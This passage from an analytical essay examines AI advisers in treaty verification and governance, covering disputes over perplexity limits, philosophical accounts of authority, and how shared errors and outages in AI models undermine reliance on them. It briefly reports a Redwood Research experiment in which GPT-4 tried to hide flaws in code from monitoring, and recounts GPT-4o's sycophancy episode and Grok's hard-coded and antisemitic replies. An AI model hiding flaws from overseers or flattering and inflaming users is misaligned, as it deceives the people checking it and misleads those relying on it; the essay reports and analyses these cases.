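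Shulman also proposes that a weaker model, which the lagging country trusts, should cross-examine the stronger one. This can work because checking an argument is often easier than finding it. Suppose the stronger model warns that a clause in a draft treaty would let a country hide a factory. The weaker model might never have spotted the loophole on its own, but it can follow the explanation step by step. Shulman cites an experiment by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in which GPT-4 tried to hide flaws in code while researchers tested ways of keeping them out. The researchers made some progress but didn't catch every flaw.

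Using a weaker AI model to cross-examine a stronger one works better when the stronger model is negotiating than when it is forecasting. A proposed deal can be judged clause by clause, but a forecast of 55% depends on how the model weighed hundreds of considerations. The weaker model could check the sources for every consideration and still not notice what the stronger model had left out.

### Disputes over what to measure

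A treaty needs a standard of measurement as well as an inspector, and the parties may disagree about the standard. AI companies had such a disagreement in November and December 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use a measure called perplexity to compare their models and help set shared safety standards. Eight days later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. They called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which developers could pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards, and backed perplexity as a way to track progress.

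Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss. Under a limit, developers could not train models with a perplexity below some agreed value.

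The measure is useful because it is a single number and has kept tracking progress while other tests became too easy. But *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) notes that OpenAI measured its 13 models on text from its own codebase. Another company can't repeat that test, and its models might predict OpenAI's code badly without being any less capable.

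In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw drawbacks in using pretraining loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Lorica also reports that Anthropic expects a cap to push developers towards reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and to give them time to find better training methods.

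The disagreement was about competitive advantage as well as engineering. A company that is good at reinforcement learning would lose less from a cap on pretraining than one that isn't, and any other measure would also favour somebody. States would face the same problem with higher stakes. Even if an AI inspector measured perplexity perfectly, they would still have to agree on whether perplexity was the right thing to limit.

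Developers could also cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, and it would pass any limit while remaining extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick but would find some other cases unclear, such as a company that starts training its models to predict several words at once. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities and that experts can apply without much disagreement.

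A rule matters little until someone has the job of applying it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses their essay as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

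A trusted adviser could confidentially test every company's models on the same secret text and report only whether each had crossed the limit. Companies would then not have to publish perplexity figures, which Pachocki acknowledges shows competitors where OpenAI stands. The adviser could also look for loopholes before anyone signs, by trying to build a capable model that stays within the proposed rule. Each party would want to see the results, since a loophole known to only one party would give it an advantage.

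Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party applied it. They expect people to notice flagrant cheating and improve the standard over time. That is plausible for a voluntary standard among a few companies, because they can revise it in weeks. But two rival governments might need years to amend a treaty, and whichever one benefited from a loophole would have little reason to close it quickly.

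## Whether an AI adviser's authority would be legitimate

Philosophers have long argued about why anyone should accept a third party's ruling. Thomas Hobbes points out in *Leviathan* (1651) that even skilled accountants make mistakes, and that a total doesn't become correct because many people approve it. When two people disagree about an account, they must agree to treat some arbitrator's reasoning as right, or their dispute will "either come to blows, or be undecided". Hobbes thinks the same is true of all debates. He says people who demand that reason itself be the judge usually mean their own reason, and compares them to card players who treat whichever suit they hold most of as trumps.

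Hobbes's arbitrator has practical authority, since both sides must accept the ruling even if the arbitrator miscalculates. That authority comes from their consent, as it does when two companies name an AI arbitrator in a contract. But a citizen whose government follows an AI's advice may not have consented to anything. To have legitimate authority over that citizen, meaning a right to deference or obedience, the AI needs some other basis, most obviously its greater knowledge.

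### Authority as a service

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out the three claims behind it:

- *Normal justification.* An authority normally earns its standing by showing that people will follow the reasons that apply to them better if they accept its directives than if they judge for themselves.
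- *Dependence.* Its directives should rest on reasons that those people already have.
- *Preemption.* A directive replaces people's own weighing of those reasons, instead of adding one more reason to weigh.

Simple arithmetic supports preemption, even though it sounds extreme. Suppose an official is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions, an AI adviser is right about 90%, and their mistakes are independent. An official who always follows the adviser is right 90% of the time. One who overrules it in a random half of their disagreements is right only 80% of the time. Overruling the adviser helps only if the official is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it.

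These figures bear on what people should believe, which isn't enough to decide what they should do. A forecast that a town has a 30% chance of flooding doesn't settle whether to evacuate it. On Raz's account, an adviser that is better than people only at judging facts can have authority over what they do when their aims are already clear. When their aims are unclear, it must also be better at weighing their reasons.

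The test also gives different results for different people. A virologist who is right 95% of the time about viruses has no reason to defer to an adviser that is right 90% of the time. Other people may have to rely on themselves because the adviser serves them badly. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains that training a model for good average performance means accepting worse performance in rare situations, including situations involving people who seldom appear in the training data. Suppose the adviser is right 92% of the time for 95% of the population and 52% of the time for everyone else. Its average is still 90%, but people in the smaller group, who are right 70% of the time on their own, would do better without it. The adviser would have no authority over them under Raz's test, but they would still be bound by a government that acted on its advice.

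Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of government psychologists who could direct a man to better friends than he would choose himself. Politics may partly be such a matter. Lazar and Manuali count taking part in democracy as one of its values, and people can't get that value by handing the work to a machine.

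Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, argues that expertise can justify authority only if people are better at identifying the expert than at answering the original question. Suppose a citizen who is right 70% of the time must choose between an adviser that is right 90% of the time and a well-advertised rival that is right 40% of the time. Deferring makes the citizen more likely to be right only if they have more than a 60% chance of picking the better adviser. Because political authority covers a whole community, most citizens would have to identify the same expert.

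Track records can let people recognise experts whose skills they lack. Someone who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits, and people with different ideas about medicine can see which doctor's patients recover. Forecasts of rain or inflation are also easy to check afterwards. But people can check an expert's record on moral questions only against their own considered views, which are what they disagree about. So an AI adviser could earn authority on questions whose answers everyone eventually sees, but probably not on how much a society should sacrifice for its elderly. Viehoff notes that even on factual questions, determined opponents can damage people's ability to recognise experts, as climate change denial may have done.

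### Why knowing better isn't enough

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may be the best judge of whether to operate, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. The philosopher Stephen Darwall makes a similar point about financial advisers. A client who ignores good advice may lose money, but the adviser has no standing to demand obedience.

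Estlund holds that a justification of political power must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. He excludes views that are crazy or vicious, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule others, but a view can be mistaken and still qualify. So even if the pope had a direct line to God's will, that wouldn't justify forcing atheists to live by Catholic doctrine, because atheists can reasonably doubt that he has one.

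The same reasoning applies to a very accurate AI. Most Americans distrust what chatbots tell them about the government, and few of those people are crazy or vicious. By Estlund's standard, the AI could lack legitimate authority over them even if it were always correct.

The requirement of qualified acceptability is controversial. Critics doubt that there is a principled way to separate qualified views from the rest. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* argues that universal suffrage violates citizens' right to competent government, and that only competent citizens should be allowed to vote. It accepts that this restriction seems to fail the test of qualified acceptability, but considers it less unjust than letting everyone vote. If people have a right to competent government, officials who ignored a much better adviser might wrong them. That is a good argument for making officials consult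 the adviser, but it doesn't show that anyone must obey the adviser. Viehoff's argument also counts against rule by moral experts, and it doesn't rely on the disputed requirement.

What people can reasonably doubt may change with the evidence. Estlund thinks jury trials can bind people who never agreed to them. In his view, refusing to accept these trials would be wrong because everyone with a qualified view can see that they are reasonably good at separating the guilty from the innocent. An AI that had publicly forecast floods for decades with few mistakes might gain similar standing on floods. It is much harder to see how it could gain that standing on the question of whether to close schools in a pandemic.

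### How advice turns into power

The objection does not seem to apply to an adviser that only answers questions. Estlund writes that people forming opinions may use whatever sources they think best, whether or not others would accept those sources. A voter may therefore ask an AI about a tariff without anyone else's permission.

In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) proposes that LLMs replace the human experts who advise members of democratic assemblies. Human experts are scarce and busy, and they often know only one discipline or struggle to explain it. An LLM can answer every member at once and has no career to protect. Members would still debate and vote, so they could reject bad advice before it became law. Jurors similarly hear expert witnesses but reach the verdict themselves.

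The safeguard works only if members are free to reject the advice, and fear of blame can take away that freedom. In Shulman's pandemic example, officials who ignore a public forecast have no excuse if it turns out to be right. Suppose an official and the adviser disagree, and one of them must be right. The official loses only 1 unit of reputation for following bad advice, because anyone would have done the same, but loses 10 for rejecting good advice. Rejecting the advice is then the better choice for the official only if the official is more than 91% sure it is wrong, so one who is 80% sure will still follow it.

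If most officials are in this position, the adviser's answers become policy, and Estlund's question about what makes it boss applies again. This is a problem for Shulman's argument because the blame that disciplines cowardly officials also pressures conscientious ones. Voters could reduce the pressure by judging officials on the reasons they gave at the time. If that lowered the penalty for an honest mistake from 10 to 3, an official would need to be only 75% sure. But judging officials this way would also make excuses easier for those who ignored the forecast for selfish reasons.

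Advice can also gain power in a more legitimate way. Viehoff imagines citizens with a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of disease. If they can best do this by obeying the government's chief scientist, the scientist may gain authority over them. An AI could take the scientist's place. Elected representatives would still have chosen the aim and could change it, whereas nobody votes on how much blame an official will face for ignoring a forecast.

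A legislature could also create an office of public forecaster and appoint an AI to it. Viehoff points out that when authority belongs to an office, it doesn't depend on the holder being the greatest expert. If the legislature mistakenly appointed the second-best system, that system's forecasts, not the best system's, would have whatever legal force came with the office.

### Whether citizens can assess the reasons

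Although Hobbes wanted people in a dispute to accept an arbitrator, he had little respect for anyone who took conclusions on trust. He wrote that such a person "does not know anything, but only believeth", like a householder who adds up the bills without checking what each one is for.

Citizens who have to live with a decision can also object that they can't challenge reasons they can't examine. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026), call this problem "unauditable authority". A court can cross-examine an official to find out whether the stated reasons were the real ones. No one can reliably do this with an AI model, because its written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. An AI system can also make millions of decisions, too many for people to review, and trade secrets may prevent investigators from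 examining it.

Lazar and Manuali ask why a losing minority should accept an LLM's verdict. People who lose a vote can see how it was counted, but an LLM might give a different verdict if someone ran it again, and the losers can't be sure that nobody tampered with it. Lazar and Manuali therefore want to keep LLMs out of procedures for settling conflicts of interest, which they think should be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge.

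The best reply is that an adviser can show its evidence. A mathematical proof is valid whatever the mathematician was thinking. Similarly, an AI's warning that a bridge is unsafe can rest on photographs of the cracks, even if nobody knows what made the AI look for them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a 2026 paper by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research, takes a similar approach to AI systems that pursue knowledge on their own and influence what people believe. It argues that trust in these systems should depend on proven competence, claims that others can test, and good intellectual conduct, supported by technical records of where information came from.

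This reply works best when the evidence alone can settle the question, which is seldom true of forecasts. Hobbes similarly thought that being able to demonstrate knowledge to someone else was a sure sign of having it, while successful predictions were only an uncertain sign.

Human officials can be opaque too, and some act on hunches they never write down. An AI that shows its sources may be easier to check than they are. But a court can question an official under oath, and a government can dismiss one who lies. For an AI to be accountable in the same way, some person or organisation would have to answer for its mistakes.

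### Whether an adviser can separate facts from values

An adviser has to decide what to mention, what to put first and how to describe it, and each of these choices involves values. Špecián therefore worries less about LLMs inventing facts than about their imposing values on the assembly they advise, a danger that better accuracy wouldn't remove.

One remedy is to give conditional answers. Suppose a town is considering a lower speed limit, which the adviser expects to prevent two serious injuries a year and add 40,000 hours to drivers' journeys. If nothing else is at stake, anyone who thinks preventing one serious injury is worth more than 20,000 hours of drivers' time should prefer the lower limit. Supporters and opponents could both accept that statement, and the town council would still have to vote.

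Conditional answers limit the adviser's authority. In an example from Viehoff, a doctor on a plane tells another passenger how to save a heart attack victim. The passenger ought to obey, but only because of an existing duty to save the person's life. The doctor needs to know about hearts but doesn't need to be an expert on duties. Governments usually claim more authority than this, as when they tell parents to send their children to school whatever the parents think of the reasons. An adviser that gives conditional answers has the doctor's role and leaves the unconditional decisions to people.

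But the statement about the speed limit leaves out noise, trade in local shops and whether children can safely play outside. Choosing what to include depends on values, and including everything isn't practical. If a person could give each of ten considerations a low, medium or high weight, there would be 59,049 possible combinations, and the adviser would have to select a few to present.

Špecián suggests having several LLM advisers that debate each other and offer dissenting opinions. This would help, because an adviser that represented the shopkeepers would soon bring up their trade. Councillors could also enter their own weights into the system and see the result.

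Conditional answers fit the role that Lazar and Manuali do want LLMs to have. They think LLMs could help people, including those who struggle with the national language, find and understand information before a formal decision. People would then reconcile their conflicting interests by voting.

### Who sets the adviser's rules

An adviser can serve its users well even if the wrong people control it. The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives an extreme example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. George opposes the Nazis but agrees to run one of their weapons factories because he would run it worse than anyone else. Following their orders is his best way of slowing production, but it seems absurd that this gives the Nazis authority over him. Nathan Adams responds to such cases by adding to Raz's account the conditions that an authority must be trustworthy and must recognise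 the responsibility that comes with its power.

A few companies now write the rules for leading AI models, in documents often called constitutions or model specs. These influence which requests a model refuses and how it discusses sensitive subjects. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that a government that buys a model also gets the values its developer chose. They contrast this with SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. A country that loses access to SWIFT knows it is under pressure, but a ministry may not notice that its AI presents policy questions in a slanted way. Buyers can often customise a model, which reduces the problem, but only if they know what to change.

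A company might argue that people consent to its rules by continuing to use its product. John Locke similarly thought that people could consent to a government tacitly, and one version of his idea counts staying in the country as consent. David Hume objected that this is like claiming that a man carried onto a ship consents to the captain's rule because he doesn't jump into a stormy sea. Hume's objection applies to someone who can apply for welfare benefits only through a government AI, but much less to someone who can switch to another chatbot in a minute.

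Joint control is a more convincing reply. Opposing parties could each appoint half of a board that had to approve the adviser's rules, sources and any later changes, and auditors from each side could inspect the system. Both sides would then have chosen the arbitrator, as Hobbes required. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose related measures for governments, including keeping records of AI-assisted decisions, buying from several suppliers and creating ways for the public to deliberate about the rules.

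A board like this could easily deadlock. If each side has a veto, the existing rules stay in force until both agree to change them, which helps whichever side prefers those rules. The two parties might also agree at other people's expense. For example, both might want the adviser to say little about election districts drawn to protect sitting politicians. Giving some seats to randomly chosen citizens would make such deals harder.

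Each side would also need a realistic way to withdraw. Suppose that after ten years, the adviser's forecasts are built into budgets, insurance contracts and court procedures. A party that no longer trusts the adviser might stay only because leaving is too expensive, and its continued participation would then be little evidence of consent.

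## What happens when everyone relies on one source and it fails

If an adviser were built into budgets, insurance contracts and court procedures, its mistakes would affect all of them. When people use many sources, a mistake in one misleads only some of them, and the rest can object. If everyone uses the same source, nobody has a conflicting answer that could expose the mistake. Consulting several AI systems helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

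### How a shared fault defeats a majority vote

Suppose five advisers answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong on 10% of them, and the majority answer counts. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three happen to err on the same question:

- exactly three wrong: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%
- exactly four wrong: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.045%
- all five wrong: 0.1⁵ = 0.001%

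The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which advisers err. The total is about 0.9%, so voting removes more than 90% of the errors.

Now suppose half of each adviser's errors come from a fault all five share, such as a mistake in a reference work they all learned from. On 5% of questions, that fault makes all five wrong together. On the other 95%, each errs independently 5.26% of the time, which keeps its overall error rate at 10% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526). Three or more err by coincidence on only 0.13% of all questions, but the shared fault raises the majority's error rate to about 5.1%. With a thousand advisers who shared the fault, the majority would still be wrong on 5% of questions.

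| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| The majority is wrong | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| All five agree | 59% | 77% |
| A unanimous answer is wrong | 0.002% | 6.5% |

The shared fault makes the advisers agree more often, but their agreement is much weaker evidence. Choosing between the two panels by how often their members agree would therefore mean choosing the worse one.

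### How similar real models' mistakes are

Five brands of chatbot are probably closer to the right-hand column, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a model counted as wrong if it differed from their most common label. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, though fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had kept the same individual error rates but made independent errors, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

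Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel had about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more similar models could never raise that above 2.6. People disagreed a lot about a third of the sentence pairs, so some of the models' "errors" are really differences of interpretation.

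In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 math problems, and all 67 got the same 17 wrong. Voting among the models could not have corrected these errors, because no model gave the right answer. Seventeen problems are too few to estimate the rate of shared failure precisely, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as an error shared by every model. But all the models failed together more than twice as often as the correlations between pairs of models predicted, so comparing systems two at a time can understate how often all of them fail together.

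Brand names are a poor guide to whether AI models make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though neither company had announced a connection between the models. In the same study, more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. If that continues, competition on accuracy will make mistakes rarer but harder to catch by comparing models from different companies.

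*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured what users gain by pairing models from different families, using 15 models whose weights are public. If two models have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong on a share p² + r × p(1 − p) of questions. At an error rate of 10%, that share is 1% if the errors are uncorrelated. It rises to 3.3% at a correlation of 0.26, which the paper found for pairs from different families, and to 4.2% at 0.36, which it found for pairs from the same family. In the paper's data, choosing different families lowered the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. Choosing a more accurate second model may therefore help more than choosing a less similar one.

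Those two methods read the models' judgements from activity inside the network, much as Shulman hopes rival camps will do to find out what their systems represent as true. Joint acceptance of false claims was 9.1% with these methods, down from 13.3% with the written answers. But Gorbett and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to better accuracy, since the errors inside the models were at least as correlated as those in the answers. Looking inside two systems can show that their answers match what they represent as true, but both may still represent the same false claim as true.

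A model's confidence also does not reliably reveal a mistake it shares with other models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found in a small test on 46 science questions that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models were often highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

### Failures that reached every user at once

AI systems from different companies share only some of their errors, but an error in a single system can reach everyone who uses it, because the company that runs it can change its behaviour for all users overnight. Three such failures in 2025 are well documented.

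On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and together they weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

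The company could have caught this earlier, because some of its expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. It went ahead with the update because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. In a dispute, an adviser with this fault would give neither side a reason to complain.

Grok's failure on 14 May was easier to see. At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, an xAI employee changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation, and it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service. Users noticed within hours. The Associated Press's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's…* (2025) reports that xAI made fixes the same day and that the replies seemed to have stopped by the next. The company took nearly two days to explain what had happened.

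The computer scientist Jen Golbeck told the Associated Press that someone had apparently hard-coded the answer and made it appear far more often than intended. That mistake exposed the change. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, users would have had much more trouble telling the hard-coded answer from Grok's ordinary answers.

xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, review changes to them more strictly and, as Gonzales reports for the technology site eWeek, monitor the system around the clock. Less than two months later, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update brought back old instructions that told Grok to match the tone of the posts it answered and not to worry about offending people. It began praising Hitler and repeating antisemitic remarks. One neo-Nazi trope appeared more than 100 times in an hour, according to *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*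 (2025). xAI told users that it had spotted the replies the next morning, but the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) recounts.

Outsiders can also cause failures. Research cited by Marchal and colleagues shows that tampering with the data behind a model can corrupt its answers.

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called unusual. OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted about half an hour, though ChatGPT had further trouble later, and Anthropic blamed its infrastructure. SpaceXAI, which now develops Grok, reported a failure at its computing centre in Memphis, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages*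 (Xinhua, 2026) notes that the Memphis failure also affected companies that rent computing power there, but that nobody has confirmed a common cause for the outages. Even AI advisers that use separate models could depend on the same computing centre.

An outage is easier to notice than wrong answers from a system that is still running. In August 2026, users reported nonsensical replies from Grok while xAI was describing its services as operational, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). Monitoring that checks only whether a system responds will miss this kind of failure. Subtler errors, such as a forecast that is ten points too high, are far harder to recognise than nonsense.

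### Accuracy on one try and on every try

A system can also be unreliable even when nothing about it changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved interpreting images, so models should do better on everyday text questions.

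Much of this gap is simple arithmetic. If its errors are unrelated, a model that is right 97% of the time will get four out of four tries right only 89% of the time. Two opponents who separately ask it the same yes-or-no question will get contradictory answers about 6% of the time, and each can then cite the answer they prefer.

The operator could avoid this by asking the model each question many times and publishing the most common answer. That would remove most of the scattered errors and give everyone the same text to refer to. The remaining errors would be the ones the model makes nearly every time, and they would reach every reader instead of a few.

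### Slower kinds of failure

An adviser that is usually right can still make a society worse at finding things out. Suppose 20 forecasters independently estimate next year's unemployment, each with a typical error of 10 units. Their errors partly cancel, so their average has a typical error of only 2.2. Now suppose each forecaster moves halfway towards the answer of an AI adviser with a typical error of 6. Each forecaster's typical error falls from 10 to 5.8, but the average's rises from 2.2 to 3.2, because every estimate now includes the adviser's error and averaging can't cancel it.

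Real forecasters read the same newspapers and already share some errors, so the loss would usually be smaller. The loss would also disappear if the adviser were accurate enough. Still, the example shows how people can rationally choose to consult an adviser that makes their collective judgement worse.

Marchal and colleagues, who review research on this subject, expect people to frame problems and weigh evidence more alike if most of them rely on AI systems with overlapping training data and similar aims. Knowledge outside the mainstream could drop out of view, as it can when search engines rank it low. They also describe a loop in which one AI system presents a fictional story about a company's collapse as news, and other systems repeat it. A reader who checked several systems would find that they agreed, even though their only source was the fictional story. The material for such loops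 is growing, and the review cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of recent American news articles.

People may also stop producing the knowledge that the adviser needs. For example, if residents get summaries of town council meetings from a chatbot and stop buying the local paper, the paper may stop sending a reporter, and the chatbot will have nothing new to summarise. The fall in volunteer activity on Community Notes after Grok joined X could be an early case, though it may have had other causes.

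Skills can fade in the same way. Marchal and colleagues cite studies suggesting that reliance on AI weakens people's own reasoning, and they worry particularly about systems that solve problems before a person has worked out what to ask. In time, few people might be able to tell when the AI is wrong. These are mostly arguments about the future, based on short studies of today's tools. Nobody has observed a society that depended on AI for a generation.

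### What the remedies would catch

Independently built systems can catch errors that only one of them makes. In September 2026, Grok repeatedly labeled an altered photograph from Donald Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping as authentic. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Microsoft's Copilot cited insufficient evidence, as International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports. Anyone who compared the answers would have known to look further. But training a leading model is expensive, and the error studies suggest that a new one trained on the usual data would add little. The money might be better spent on other kinds of evidence, such as satellite images or household surveys, which don't inherit the mistakes in the text that models learn from.

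A published track record helps people choose an adviser, and Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes public tests of AI honesty to go with it. One test changes only the party or company attached to a position, so any change in the model's answer reveals favouritism. Another checks whether claims the model rates as 70% likely turn out true 70% of the time. Developers might train their models to pass the tests, so Forethought suggests varying them. Forethought thinks tracking the reliability of public figures is already technically feasible, but expects unreliable figures to attack their ratings and perhaps set up rival trackers. AI companies could do the same. A more serious weakness is that a track record describes the past, so any reputation GPT-4o had earned by 24 April 2025 applied to a version that most users no longer had two days later.

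Outside auditors could examine each new version. Opponents can accept one available test without agreeing on the facts. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. The test exposed between 5% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the data and the method, but it misses errors when both models are consistently wrong. Auditors also have to see what is actually running. xAI had begun publishing Grok's instructions in May, and the July failure came from old instructions that an update had reintroduced. Auditors who had to approve every change could have caught that, but they would slow urgent repairs and need a degree of access that rival states may refuse each other.

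Staged updates limit the damage while a fault is still unknown. If a company with 500 million users gives a new version to 1% of them first, a fault reaches 5 million people instead of everyone. That would have helped with Grok in July, when the fault was obvious. GPT-4o's trial users liked the flattery, so staging would have helped there only if OpenAI had measured something other than approval. OpenAI has since promised to hold back updates over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when users respond well. Staging also leaves people on different versions for a while, so two governments negotiating an agreement would need to choose one version and keep it until they had signed.

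An appeals process lets people challenge answers they doubt. It works only if the reviewer makes different mistakes from the adviser, so a second copy of the same model won't do. Human review is slow and expensive. If the adviser gave a million answers a day and users challenged 1% of them, reviewers would face 10,000 cases daily, many from people who objected only because the answer went against them. Appeals also miss errors that please the people who receive them.

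Human experts who stay in practice could hear those appeals, and their mistakes seem to overlap less than those of AI models. On Kohli's measure, human annotators had 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 for the nine models on the same sentences. Experts would be most useful if they wrote down their own estimates before seeing the adviser's, since otherwise they would drift towards its answers, as the 20 forecasters did. They could also keep essential work going during an outage. But an institution would have to pay them every year to do slowly what a machine appears to do well, and that expense is easy to cut while the machine is working.

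### Why independence makes agreement less certain

A shared adviser is supposed to bring people to the same answer, but independent systems will sometimes disagree. In the worked example, the five independent advisers all agreed on 59% of questions, while the five with a common fault all agreed on 77%. Removing the fault made unanimous answers thousands of times less likely to be wrong, but left more questions on which each side could cite an adviser in its favour. Similarly, when the two fact-checking bots on X contradicted each other, this exposed errors but gave each side of an argument something to quote.

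When questions are hard, accepting only unanimous answers leaves many of them open and can still let errors through. Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer for only 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and about one in eleven of those answers was wrong.

The parties can reduce the trouble by deciding in advance how to handle split answers. For forecasts, they might use the middle figure and publish the range. For a yes-or-no question, they might treat it as unresolved and send it to human experts. If they wait until the answers arrive, each side will favour the rule that lets it win.

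How independent the parties should want their advisers to be depends on what a mistake would do. Two countries that need a boundary between their fishing fleets may be content with any reasonable line, so a single system that clearly proposes one could serve them better than five that disagree. But an unsafe vaccine will harm the same number of people however many systems have approved it, so parties judging a vaccine's safety should prefer advisers that are likely to catch one another's mistakes, even though those advisers will sometimes leave them without an agreed answer.
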